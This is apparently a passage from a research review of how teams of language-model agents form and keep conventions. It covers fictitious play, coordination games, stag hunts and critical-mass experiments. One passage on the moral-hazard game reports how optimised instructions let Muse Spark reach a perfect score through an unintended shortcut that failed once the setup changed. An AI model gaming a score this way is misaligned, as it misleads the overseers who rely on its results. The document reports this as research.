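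In about 95% of 1,000 games, best-responding to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the actual play did. Llama's play achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and best-responding to the decoded estimate would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The 95% figure includes small gains, because a model that gives some probability to the worse action loses at least a little. But the conclusion held when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action, and when they used the estimates the models stated in words instead of the decoded ones.

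The decoded estimates were close to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, which are the beliefs a fictitious player holds. The models therefore had roughly the right beliefs but erred in choosing the best response to them. The names of the actions caused part of this error. When the best response was action A, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but when it was action B, they gave it much less. Swapping the labels confirmed that the models favored the letter A, not the option listed first. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the activations to shift a model's belief, its choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

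The models' beliefs also became less reliable in longer games. In one test, the opponent was one of two types, each with a known strategy, so a given action should have shifted the log-odds between the types by the same amount whenever it occurred. By round 10, the correlation between the models' actual and correct updates had fallen below half its initial value, and Llama's updates had become too small. Fictitious players also give each new observation less weight as their record grows, but in this test the weight should have stayed constant.

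This counts against the view that convergence makes a team predictable, because an analyst who knew the payoffs and the agents' beliefs would still often misjudge their choices. It doesn't clearly reduce the risk of poor conventions either. An agent that best-responds unreliably may leave a bad convention, but a bias towards one label could also lead it into one. The opponents in these games never changed their strategies, so the failures did not come from the changes that the third view emphasises. The failures may also be temporary, since the gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions, though it reopened in games with three.

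### Cooperation out of habit

Agents can also succeed as a group while largely ignoring the game's payoffs. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games in which six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses it with probability p.

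If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). The group therefore does better by reaching the target only when p is above one half. A group that responded to the payoffs would contribute nothing at low risk and 20 units each at high risk.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share. Strong risk aversion could explain why models contributed to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, but not why Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 also contributed when the risk was zero. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing in that case. In separate calls, the researchers asked which strategy would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their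 answers with the risk, but their contributions barely changed across the positive risks.

Huynh and colleagues then ran 1,000 games in which one model played with five scripted partners. The models played optimally in only 186, and in all of those the best choice was the equal share. When the partners never contributed, the target was out of reach, so the best response was to give nothing, but the models gave about 8 to 31 units. Some of this may have been sensible exploration, since the models didn't know that their partners followed scripts. But Qwen and Grok each gave more than 11 units after the target had become impossible to reach, when no belief about their partners could have justified giving anything.

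The models responded to their partners. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions. Risk, alone or in combination with partner type, explained at most 5%, whereas it would have explained half for a player that always best-responded. When the prompt told players that only their own final payoff counted, most models gave much less at zero risk, and GPT-5.6 Luna's contributions rose from 7.7 units at a 10% risk to 20.1 at 90%. A model that hardly responds to payoffs under one prompt may therefore respond to them under another.

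The players in this game have separate payoffs, so it doesn't directly test a team with one score. But it shows that a team can be predictable for reasons unrelated to fictitious play. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target every time because nearly all of them put in 2 units per round, whatever the risk. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, mainly because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. Someone who had watched only the Gemini groups would have had no reason to expect this, which is the third view's point about teams that change.

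### Agents that look ahead

Fictitious players never accept a short-term loss to leave a poor convention, even when the gain would soon outweigh the loss. In the format game, an agent that switched from CSV to JSON would score 0 for four rounds against a partner with a ten-round window. The partner would then switch too, and the pair would have made up the loss eight rounds after the first agent switched. An agent that could predict its partner's reaction would switch.

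*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compares short-sighted and forward-looking agents. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each of five repeated games 20 times, for at least 200 rounds each time. They either chose directly with reasoning switched off, predicted the partner's next move and responded to it, or inferred the partner's whole strategy and simulated where each plan would lead. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 was consistent with any equilibrium, and how often it followed a particular cooperative path.

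| Procedure | Any equilibrium | Cooperative path |
|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% in all five |
| Predict the next move and respond | 100% in all five | 0% in all five |
| Infer the strategy and plan ahead | 100% in all five | 99.5% to 100% |

One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner loses 5. Defecting earns more in the next round whatever an agent predicts its partner will do, so a short-sighted agent defects. An agent that expects three rounds of retaliation can work out that defecting gains it 2 points once and then loses it at least 3 in each of the next three rounds.

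Kang also responds to the objection that a learning partner isn't stationary. The partner's actions change, but if its way of learning stays the same, so does its plan for responding to any history. Another agent can learn to predict the partner's actions if its own starting beliefs give that plan some weight. Kang proves that when all agents learn to predict one another and their responses become nearly optimal over the long run, their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game. If they predict only the next move, their play approaches an equilibrium of the single round. This weakens the third view in cases where agents merely adapt to one another. The result doesn't cover cases where an operator replaces a model midway, because the plan then changes.

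The prompt helped the agents considerably by describing the cooperative path and telling them to expect that the partner might follow it, so they didn't have to discover a good plan themselves. When the agents also had to learn the payoffs from noisy rewards, the forward-looking ones followed the path 73% to 79% of the time, and the others at most 15%. None of the five games had a single shared score. Looking ahead makes escape from a poor convention possible, but the agent must also believe that its partner will follow. Even for agents that plan ahead, staying on CSV forever is an equilibrium of the repeated format game, since neither gains by leaving if it expects the other to stay regardless.

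### Systems that use fictitious play by design

Some developers build fictitious play into their agents. The performance of these agents is evidence that the rule is useful, but it doesn't show that a language model would follow the rule unprompted.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first describe models that seemed not to learn from repeated play. Two Gemini-2.5-Flash agents negotiated a price 20 times, with access to their full history, under 49 pairings of prompts. In most pairings, the average reward was about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five. One obstacle to using fictitious play here is that people and models rarely repeat a message word for word, so there are no frequencies to count.

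Their system gets around this with a second model that imitates the opponent's average behaviour in past negotiations. The agent drafts five possible moves, simulates the rest of the negotiation after each one, and makes the move with the best simulated result. With Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, the method raised average rewards in all twelve combinations of model, game and position. In a game where both sides could gain from trade, the two agents' combined result was highest when both used the method. Like ordinary fictitious play, the method assumes that the opponent's behaviour is stationary.

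*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies fictitious play to strategies written in plain language. Each agent represents one party to a decision. In every round, a model summarises each party's strategies so far, and each agent writes a new strategy to do well against the summaries of the other parties' strategies. After four rounds, the system returns a summary of each party's strategies.

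Across 13 competitive games and negotiations, this method averaged 0.533 against rival methods, barely above the 0.527 for a method that prompts a model to reason about the other side. Its lead was clearer when an opponent spent ten rounds looking for weaknesses, with a worst-case score of 0.421 against 0.369. Shen and colleagues also tried a version that responds only to the latest strategies, like fictitious play with a window of one. This version scored lower on both measures, at 0.491 and 0.374, but did much better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it quickly settled on constant defection.

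A developer could use such methods to bring a team's behaviour closer to the theorems' assumptions. But Shen and colleagues leave open which equilibrium their method selects when a game has several, so a team built this way could still settle on a poor one.

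## Which conventions do agent groups settle on, and how good are they?

Settling on a convention hurts a team only if a better one was available. Many experiments on conventions among language models can't show this harm because every option gives the same reward. They do show what makes a group pick one option over another, and the same influences could lead a team to a worse option when the rewards differ.

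### Names of equal value

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested groups of 24 agents, with each group made up of copies of one model. The agents played nearly the same ten-letter game as Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's, with the same payoffs but no network, so any two agents could meet. The letters served as names. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention a group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter, and groups of 200 agents did too.

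Some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Part of the reason is that agents preferred some letters from the start. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, most chose A on their first move, and the groups always settled on A. But a bias also appeared where agents had no initial preference. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M chose M in 50.8% of first moves, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but their groups still tended to settle on M.

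The choices that Flint Ashery and colleagues report for these agents show that the bias comes in after two interactions in which the partners used different names. A fictitious player would be indifferent in that case, having seen each name once. After one interaction, an agent chose the name its partner had just used at least 95% of the time. After two interactions in which both partners had used the same name, it chose that name about 99% of the time or more. A fictitious player would make the same choice in both cases.

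| Agent's own two choices | Partners' two choices | Chance that the agent now chooses M |
|---|---|---|
| Q, M | M, Q | 55% |
| M, Q | Q, M | 85% |
| Q, Q | Q, M | 94% |
| M, M | M, Q | 16% |

The first two rows are mirror images, as are the last two, so if an agent treated the letters alike, its chances of choosing M would add up to 100% in each pair. Instead they add up to 140% and 110%, and over all four rows the agent chooses M 62% of the time. Fictitious play needs a rule for breaking ties, and here the model's bias towards M acts as one. Because every agent is a copy with the same bias, their partners see M more often, and M's lead grows.

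### Have the models seen this game before?

In *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the models were reproducing conventions from their training data. They showed a model the prompt and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would converge. The model identified the game as a coordination game, recommended repeating the successful move, and predicted rapid convergence. Barrie and Törnberg also object that agreement is trivial if agents keep using whichever name last worked.

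In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the model was describing a game between two players. When they asked several models directly, every answer was that there was a single opponent. Advice suited to two players would not produce agreement across a group, because if each pair kept the first name it matched on, different pairs would keep different names.

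They add that a memorised script would not explain why agents gave up an agreed name when a committed minority kept using another, or why some Llama 3.1 groups left the weaker name without such a minority. A model also could not use knowledge of the game to work out which of several equal letters should win.

The reply is convincing against the idea that the models recited a known outcome, but less so against the milder objection that training taught them a rule, such as "use the name your partner just used", which led the group to agree. Fictitious play could still describe the choices in that case, since the theory makes no assumption about where a rule comes from. But models might not follow a rule learned in training when a task looks less like a textbook game.

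### Luck in small groups, leanings in large ones

Even when groups favor one convention on average, chance can affect which one a single run settles on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the group to measure how much chance matters. Running thousands of language models at once would have been too expensive, so they recorded the probability that a model would choose each of two words after every possible history, and simulated agents that chose with those probabilities.

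In small groups, a word that got ahead by chance in the first few interactions soon filled most agents' memories, so either word could win. In larger groups, early luck averaged out and the model's leanings mattered more. With GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the group grew. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

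The winning word was not always the one that agents preferred at the start. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their first move, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models with nearly the same first choices could also settle on different words. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Testing a single agent is therefore a poor guide to what a group will do. Testing a small group can also mislead, because groups of thousands may always settle on a word that groups of 24 favor only slightly.

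### The first choice

Fictitious play takes an agent's starting counts as given. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured something close to these counts for language models in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a letter and nine other things, with no history to go on. Some prompts asked only for a valid answer, some rewarded matching another participant, and some rewarded differing from one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

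| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Matching rewarded | Differing rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Two copies of a model can thus often coordinate before they have learned anything about each other, partly because they share habits and partly because they respond to the reward. When the prompt rewarded matching, 79% of the models' answers to the number question were 1, compared with 6% when it didn't. But three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, matched their copies less often when matching was rewarded.

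Shared habits hurt agents that need to act differently. Suppose two fictitious players score 1 if they take different tasks, A and B, and 0 if they take the same one. If both start with counts of 1 for A and 1.5 for B, each expects the other to take B, so both take A. That raises each player's count for A to 2, so both take B next, and they keep switching together forever, even though the game has two equilibria in which both score 1. Real models are less rigid because they choose partly at random. Ballestero and colleagues found that raising the randomness reduced matching in all three conditions, which helped when agents had to differ and hurt when they had to match.

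### A safer option that pays less

None of this measures whether a group picks a good convention, because testing that requires options of unequal value. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a game with such options. Two agents each choose an option in their own case, without knowing which option is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out, by making a query that lowers its payoff by 0.10, and it can then send a warning. An agent that queries also gives up a local task worth 0.35. Each agent earns 0.15 for a correct choice in its own case, and if both choose correctly, each earns another 0.50.

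The payoffs below assume that agents always pass on and use the warnings, and that they choose wrongly without them. The game is symmetric, and P is a potential function for it.

| | Agent 2: query | Agent 2: local task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: query | 0.55, 0.55 (P = 0.05) | −0.10, 0.50 (P = 0) |
| Agent 1: local task | 0.50, −0.10 (P = 0) | 0.35, 0.35 (P = 0.45) |

Both agents querying and both doing local tasks are strict equilibria, and the first pays each agent 0.20 more. Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 will query with probability p. Its expected payoffs are

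query: 0.55p − 0.10(1 − p) = 0.65p − 0.10

local task: 0.50p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.15p + 0.35

Querying is better only if 0.50p > 0.45, so p must be above 0.9. An agent loses 0.05 by leaving mutual querying and 0.45 by leaving mutual local work. The potential has these same values at the two equilibria, so it is highest at mutual local work, even though both agents get a lower payoff there.

Although its payoffs are private, the game has a potential, so it counts as an identical-interest game in the wider sense, like the stag hunt. The convergence theorem therefore applies. With even starting beliefs, fictitious play predicts that both agents do local tasks in every round. If each agent's starting belief were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, both would begin with local tasks 81% of the time and both with queries 1% of the time. In larger teams, an agent needs more confidence in each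 of the others before it should query, because the 0.50 requires every agent to query. In a team of ten, an agent should query only if it expects each of the others to do so with a probability above 98.8%.

The prediction would change if both agents cared about their combined payoff, which is 1.10 if both query, 0.70 if neither does and 0.40 if only one does. Each agent would then query whenever p was above 0.3, so a pair with even beliefs would start with the better convention and keep it.

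### What the models chose

Malenfant tested fourteen open-weight models and four others. The table shows the four others and Nemotron-3 Ultra, the largest open-weight model.

| Model | Agents that queried | Agents that earned the local reward | Pairs with both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 10% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 0% | 22% |
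| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 24% | 20% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 71% | 0% |

Nine of the other open-weight models queried less than 15% of the time. Some of them mostly produced output that the game could not read, so the low rates don't show that all nine preferred local tasks. Muse Spark's failures were also partly due to unreadable output, as its agents never earned the local reward.

Each episode was independent, so these figures describe where a pair would begin, not where it would settle. A pair of GPT-5.6 Sol agents would begin on the better convention, contrary to what fictitious play predicts for agents that start with even beliefs. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of 90% is exactly the dividing line between the two conventions, so a fictitious player paired with Opus would be close to indifferent in the long run.

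GPT-5.6 Sol might have queried because it was very confident in its partner, or because it cared about the pair's joint result. Malenfant's tests at other query costs favour the second explanation. Above a cost of 0.15, an agent maximising its own payoff would not query, whatever it believed about its partner. But GPT-5.6 Sol queried 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30, and 4% at 0.40. The switch comes where mutual querying no longer gives a higher payoff than mutual local work. An agent that gave its partner even odds of querying would also switch there if it maximised the pair's average payoff. Claude Opus 4.8 switched at about the same point, going from 100% when queries were free to 46% at 0.30 and 13% at 0.40.

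In another test, the partner was a script that always queried, and Malenfant varied how much of the team reward went to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol now followed its own payoff closely, always querying when that raised its payoff slightly and never when that lowered it slightly. Fable 5 queried in 98% of the decisions where querying lowered its payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In the main game, it queried only 27% of the time. The way a task presents the partner and the reward can therefore change a model's starting choice more than the payoffs do.

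A pair can also reach the top score by a convention that nobody intended, so the score alone doesn't show that a convention is sound. Malenfant used a program called GEPA to rewrite the models' instructions in ways that raised the score. For Muse Spark, success rose from 22% to 100%, while queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the main game, the option that looks best is always the unsafe one, and the new instructions were to take the one that looks second best. When Malenfant placed the unsafe option independently of how good it looked, Muse Spark succeeded 12.5% of the time with the new instructions and 89% with the original ones.

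### Stag hunts with language models

In the moral-hazard game, the better option is also much riskier. Experimenters can vary this risk in the stag hunt. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which choosing hare always earns 2, and choosing stag earns 4 if enough agents choose it and nothing otherwise. When every agent's choice was counted as the agent made it, five of the seven models earned the maximum of 4 in every game. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.64, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.56.

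These games made coordination easy, however. The fully honest ones had only two agents, and in some of them a single stag hunter was enough to succeed. The agents also chose in turn, so the second could see what the first had done, and they were prompted to help the group reach the "best equilibrium". A team choosing simultaneously, without being told that one equilibrium is better, would find coordination harder.

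The researchers then made some agents unreliable by having the program reverse their choices, both in the record that other agents saw and in the count that decided the payoffs. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters to succeed, the share of rounds in which at least three agents originally chose stag fell only from 97% to 78% as the number of reversed agents rose from one to four. The actual success rate fell from 97% to 12%, mostly because the program changed stag choices to hare.

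An agent in this setting should choose stag if it thinks each of the others will do so with a probability above about 0.39. A fictitious player that thought the others were as likely to choose stag as not would therefore choose stag, so the high rate of stag choices doesn't show that the models took a risk it would have avoided. Across all settings, the models' choices agreed with threshold rules of this kind 83% to 85% of the time. This is weaker support for fictitious play than it appears, because an agent that always chose stag would also agree with the rule in many rounds.

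*NetworkGames* (2025) had an even lower threshold and a worse result. Pairs of agents with personality descriptions in their prompts played a stag hunt. Each agent got 5 if both chose stag and 1 if both chose hare. If they chose differently, the one that chose hare got 3 and the other got nothing. Stag is payoff-dominant, and it is also risk-dominant because it is the best response whenever the partner's chance of choosing it is above one third. The agents chose it only 52.7% of the time. Those with "feeling" personalities chose it significantly more often than those with "thinking" personalities, although all had the same payoffs.

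### Copies that expect to move together

Agents that are copies of one model might escape a poor convention through reasoning that fictitious play leaves out. Each could reason that if it decides to switch, its partner is probably making the same decision. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) formalises this with b, the probability that the partner makes the same switch. In the format game, two agents on CSV would switch to JSON if b were above 0.5. In Malenfant's game, two agents doing local tasks would start to query if b were above 0.69. When b is 1, as for exact copies, Kundu and colleagues prove that the agents must play whichever shared strategy has the highest payoff. When b is 0, their condition reduces to a Nash equilibrium, and the poor convention survives.

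Some models do reason this way when told how similar they are to the other player. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, six of nine models always defected when told they were 0% similar and always cooperated when told they were 100% similar. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. In the stag hunt, the similarity score affected choices mostly when it was low. The models made single decisions with a stated score, so these results don't show that two copies with a long history of choosing CSV would disregard that history and switch together.

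### Payoffs, priors and history

The model and its prompt predict where a team starts better than the payoffs do. GPT-5.6 Sol always queried in a game that requires 90% confidence in others, while the agents in *NetworkGames* chose stag only about half the time in a game that requires 33%. If payoffs alone decided the outcome, agents would have chosen the better option more often in the second game. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differed, but Malenfant also found query rates from almost zero to 100% within a single game at identical payoffs. Payoffs do affect some models, as the tests with different query costs show. Early luck matters most in small groups whose members lean only slightly towards one option.

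Operators can shift these leanings unintentionally by keeping the models that score best. Huynh and colleagues simulated this selection for their game of shared contributions, using the payoffs that each mixture of models earned. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least and so kept more than the rest of its group. In larger populations, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, where groups of Gemini agents reach the best joint result. At low risk it still favoured Qwen, whose groups earn far less than they could. If teammates shared one score, an agent could not get ahead of the others by contributing less, though an operator could still compare whole teams.

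We don't yet know how often teams end up below their best equilibrium, because none of these experiments combines a single shared score, conventions of unequal value and enough rounds to settle. In Malenfant's main game, 16 of the 18 models got both cases right less than 30% of the time, but the failures include unreadable output and lost warnings as well as pairs that preferred the safer task. Pooling the payoffs might not be enough to bring the weaker pairs to the better equilibrium. A fictitious player maximizing the total would still need to see its partner query more than 30% of the time, and Fable 5 and nine of the open-weight models queried less often than that. Unless the pooled score changed their first choices, such pairs would tend to settle on local tasks, for a total of 0.70 instead of 1.10.

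## How hard is a settled convention to change?

A team that follows fictitious play without error never leaves a strict equilibrium, so it would keep a poor convention indefinitely. But real agents make errors, and sometimes enough of them occur close together to move the team away from its convention. How long a convention lasts depends on how many errors it takes to break it and how often the agents make them.

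### Adaptive play

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, analysed how hard a settled convention is to change with a model called adaptive play. In each round, every agent draws a random sample of k rounds from the last m and best-responds to the actions in that sample. Occasionally it takes another action by mistake. Young's players come from a large population and consult a common record, but the same reasoning works for two agents that play each other repeatedly.

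Even when agents make no errors, sampling can end repeated failures to coordinate, as inertia can, because agents that read different parts of the record don't always switch together. Bokrantz explains in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (2010) that error-free players in coordination games settle on a convention with probability one if their samples are small enough relative to the record. Which convention they settle on depends on the early rounds.

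When agents sometimes make mistakes, no convention is permanent, but some last much longer than others. A convention is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time a group spends on it does not shrink to zero as the error rate does. Usually only one convention is stochastically stable, and which one it is does not depend on where the group starts.

### Counting the errors

Suppose two hunters in the stag hunt have settled on stag, and each samples ten of the last twenty rounds. If hunter 1 mistakenly chooses hare three times, hunter 2 may draw a sample that contains all three mistakes. Seven stags in ten is less than the three quarters needed to make stag the better choice, so hunter 2 chooses hare. If hunter 2 draws a few such samples in a row, hunter 1 has a reason to choose hare too, and the pair can then settle on hare. Switching back to stag takes eight mistakes, because a hunter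 must see at least eight stags in ten before it prefers stag.

When the error rate ε is small, the chance of leaving stag is roughly proportional to ε³ and the chance of leaving hare to ε⁸. Making errors ten times rarer therefore makes departures from stag 1,000 times rarer and departures from hare 100 million times rarer. As a result, the pair spends nearly all its time on hare, the worse convention.

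Young proved that in every two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, only a risk-dominant equilibrium can be stochastically stable. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached the same conclusion for symmetric games in a model where errors disturb a whole population. If both actions have the same worst payoff, their model selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, extended this to games with more players and actions, showing that if every mismatch pays zero, no stable convention is worse for everyone than another.

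The table applies the same count, with samples of ten, to games from earlier sections.

| Game | Errors to leave the better convention | Errors to leave the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 | 8 |
| Stag hunt with pooled payoffs | 7 | 4 |
| Format game | 7 | 4 |
| Penalty game, k = −100 | 1 | 2 |

If the hunters pool their payoffs, rare errors favour stag instead. But a shared score does not always lead a team to the better convention. In the penalty game, suppose both agents use new layout X, and one writes in new layout Y by mistake. A partner that samples nine Xs and that one Y expects −1 from X and 0 from the old layout, so it returns to the old layout. Leaving the old layout takes two errors rather than one, so when errors are rare, the team scores 2 most of the time, although it could score 10.

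That result assumes that agents make errors that lose many points as often as errors that lose few. In log-linear learning, agents revise one at a time, respond to their partner's current action, and choose with the same kind of noise as Swenson and Poor's players. Writing Y against X loses 110 points, so they almost never do it. According to *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024), this rule leads to the equilibrium with the highest potential, which for a team with one score is the best joint choice. In the penalty game with the noise level λ at 0.5, the pair would leave the old layout after about 58 rounds on average, and a new one after about a billion. In the ordinary stag hunt, the potential is highest at hare, so the rule still favours hare.

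The outcome also depends on the learning rule. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023) cites a result that randomly matched players who copy the highest earner settle on the payoff-dominant convention, even when the other convention is risk-dominant.

### How long the wait is

Stochastic stability describes behaviour over an infinite run, and a group can take longer to reach the favoured convention than any deployment lasts. Sandholm's *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory* (1998) illustrates this with an example that has the same payoffs as the format game. In each period, every member of a group errs with probability ε, and then all members best-respond to the resulting mix of choices. A group on CSV moves to JSON only if more than a third of its members err in the same period. With 200 members and ε = 10%, the expected wait is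 6.6 × 10¹⁸ periods, or about 200 billion years at one period per second.

Teams of AI agents are often much smaller than this. The same model gives these average waits before a team leaves CSV.

| Agents | Rounds at a 10% error rate | Rounds at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 1,020 |
| 10 | 78 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 263,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 200 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | over 10⁸⁰ |

Ten agents with a 10% error rate would leave CSV within a hundred rounds or so and then stay on JSON for about 110,000. Lock-in to CSV is brief for a small, error-prone team and practically permanent for a team that is large or rarely errs. But these agents respond only to the latest round. If they responded to a longer record, one bad round would rarely be enough to change the convention, and switches would take longer to happen.

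### Ways to shorten it

The waits are long partly because everyone meets everyone, so a large share of the group has to err at once. Sandholm contrasts this with a model by the economist Glenn Ellison in which agents stand in a circle and each meets only its two neighbours. In the format game, an agent with one neighbour on each format expects a payoff of 1 from JSON and 0.5 from CSV. If two adjacent agents switch to JSON by mistake, each stays with it because the other is using it, and their outer neighbours join them in the next round. JSON then spreads by two agents per round. With 200 agents and a 10% error rate, at least one adjacent pair errs together in about 84% of rounds.

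The convention that spreads this way is the risk-dominant one, so in a stag hunt everyone on the circle would quickly switch to hare. Not all sparse networks speed up convergence. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) notes that on some, such as random graphs, the time to converge can grow exponentially with the number of players. *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008) adds that the number of neighbours each agent has does not determine the speed.

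Letting agents support both conventions can help the better one spread. Sandholm considers a stag hunt played between neighbours on a circle. Two stag hunters get 5 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If one agent hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 4. An agent with one neighbour of each kind expects 2.5 from stag and 3 from hare. If it could match each neighbour's choice, with c deducted from its payoff, it would expect 3.5 − c, so it chooses to match when c is below 0.5. Once both its neighbours choose stag or can match it, the agent can avoid the deduction by choosing stag alone. Stag then spreads through the circle. A coding agent that reads and writes both formats during a migration is similar to an agent that matches its neighbours.

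Competition between groups can do the same without errors. In Oechssler's *Competition Among Conventions* (1993), each convention begins as the custom of one town, and players meet only people in their own town but occasionally get a chance to move. A hare hunter earning 3 can move to the stag town, hunt stag and earn 4. Oechssler proves that if the best symmetric equilibria are strict, this process can settle only on an efficient convention. An operator who ran several teams and copied the best one would get a similar effect, but only if at least one team had found the better convention.

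In theory, communication also helps agents leave a poor convention. In the models Sandholm reviews, messages start with no meaning, and one that nobody uses can become a signal between agents willing to try the better convention. But the expected wait for a message to fall out of use grows exponentially with group size. Language-model agents already share a language, so one of them could propose the switch. If the team shares a single score, the proposer has no reason to mislead the others. In Sandholm's stag hunt, a proposer might mislead its partner, because it gains if the partner hunts stag, whatever it plans to do itself.

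### Critical mass in groups of language models

Experimenters have measured resistance to change more directly by adding agents that always use the alternative convention. The critical mass is the smallest share of these agents that makes the rest switch. It was about 25% in the human experiments of Centola and colleagues (2018). *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which measurable features of a human group predicted its tipping point.

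Flint Ashery and colleagues ran this test on their groups of language models, with two names of equal value. The favoured name in the table is the one that groups of that model tend to choose when they start with no history.

| Model | Critical mass against the favoured name | Critical mass against the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
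| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 46% |

A figure of 0% means that the group abandoned the name without any dissenters. For all models except Llama 3, dissenters had only 30 rounds per agent to change the group's choice, so smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time.

Fictitious play gives a benchmark for these figures. Suppose the agents in a large group remember five interactions, the two names are equally good, and a share c of the group always uses the alternative. If a share x of the others uses it too, each partner uses it with probability c + (1 − c)x. An ordinary agent switches when at least three of its last five partners did so. The group can rest near the old name only if some small x satisfies

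x = probability of at least 3 in 5, when each has probability c + (1 − c)x

This is possible until c reaches about 16.5%. In the format game, two JSONs in five are enough to make an agent leave CSV, and the critical mass for moving the group from CSV to JSON falls to about 3%. Moving the group from JSON to CSV takes a critical mass of about 40%. In the ordinary stag hunt, moving a group from hare to stag takes about 40%, and moving it back takes 3%.

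Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the closest to the fictitious play benchmark for names with equal payoffs. The Llama 3 and 3.1 groups look more like fictitious players whose conventions have unequal payoffs, although both names paid the same. A model's preference for one name can therefore have the same effect as a difference in payoffs.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured such leanings for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Each agent saw what all the others supported and then chose a side, with no payoffs and no memory of earlier rounds. If m is the margin between the two sides, from −1 to 1, the chance of choosing the first side closely followed

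½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where β measures conformity and h the model's own leaning. Noisy fictitious players with a long record would follow the same curve. For them, h would equal (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the payoffs from matching on each side and a mismatch pays nothing. In the format game, h is one third.

When conformity is strong and its members' own leaning is weak, a group can stay for a very long time on the side they would not otherwise choose. This was possible for over 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. In some of these cases, a temporary group of stubborn agents moved the others, and the change lasted after the stubborn agents were removed. The agents had no memory and responded to what the others were currently doing, so clearing memory would not have restored the earlier state.

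### Who interacts with whom

In those experiments, any agent could meet or observe any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, using choice probabilities recorded from four models. With dissenters placed at random, limiting each agent to four neighbours instead of connecting it to everyone lowered the median critical mass against the favoured word from 29% to 13% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 12% for GPT-4o. The critical mass barely changed for QwQ-32B and rose from 24% to 31% for Llama 3.1.

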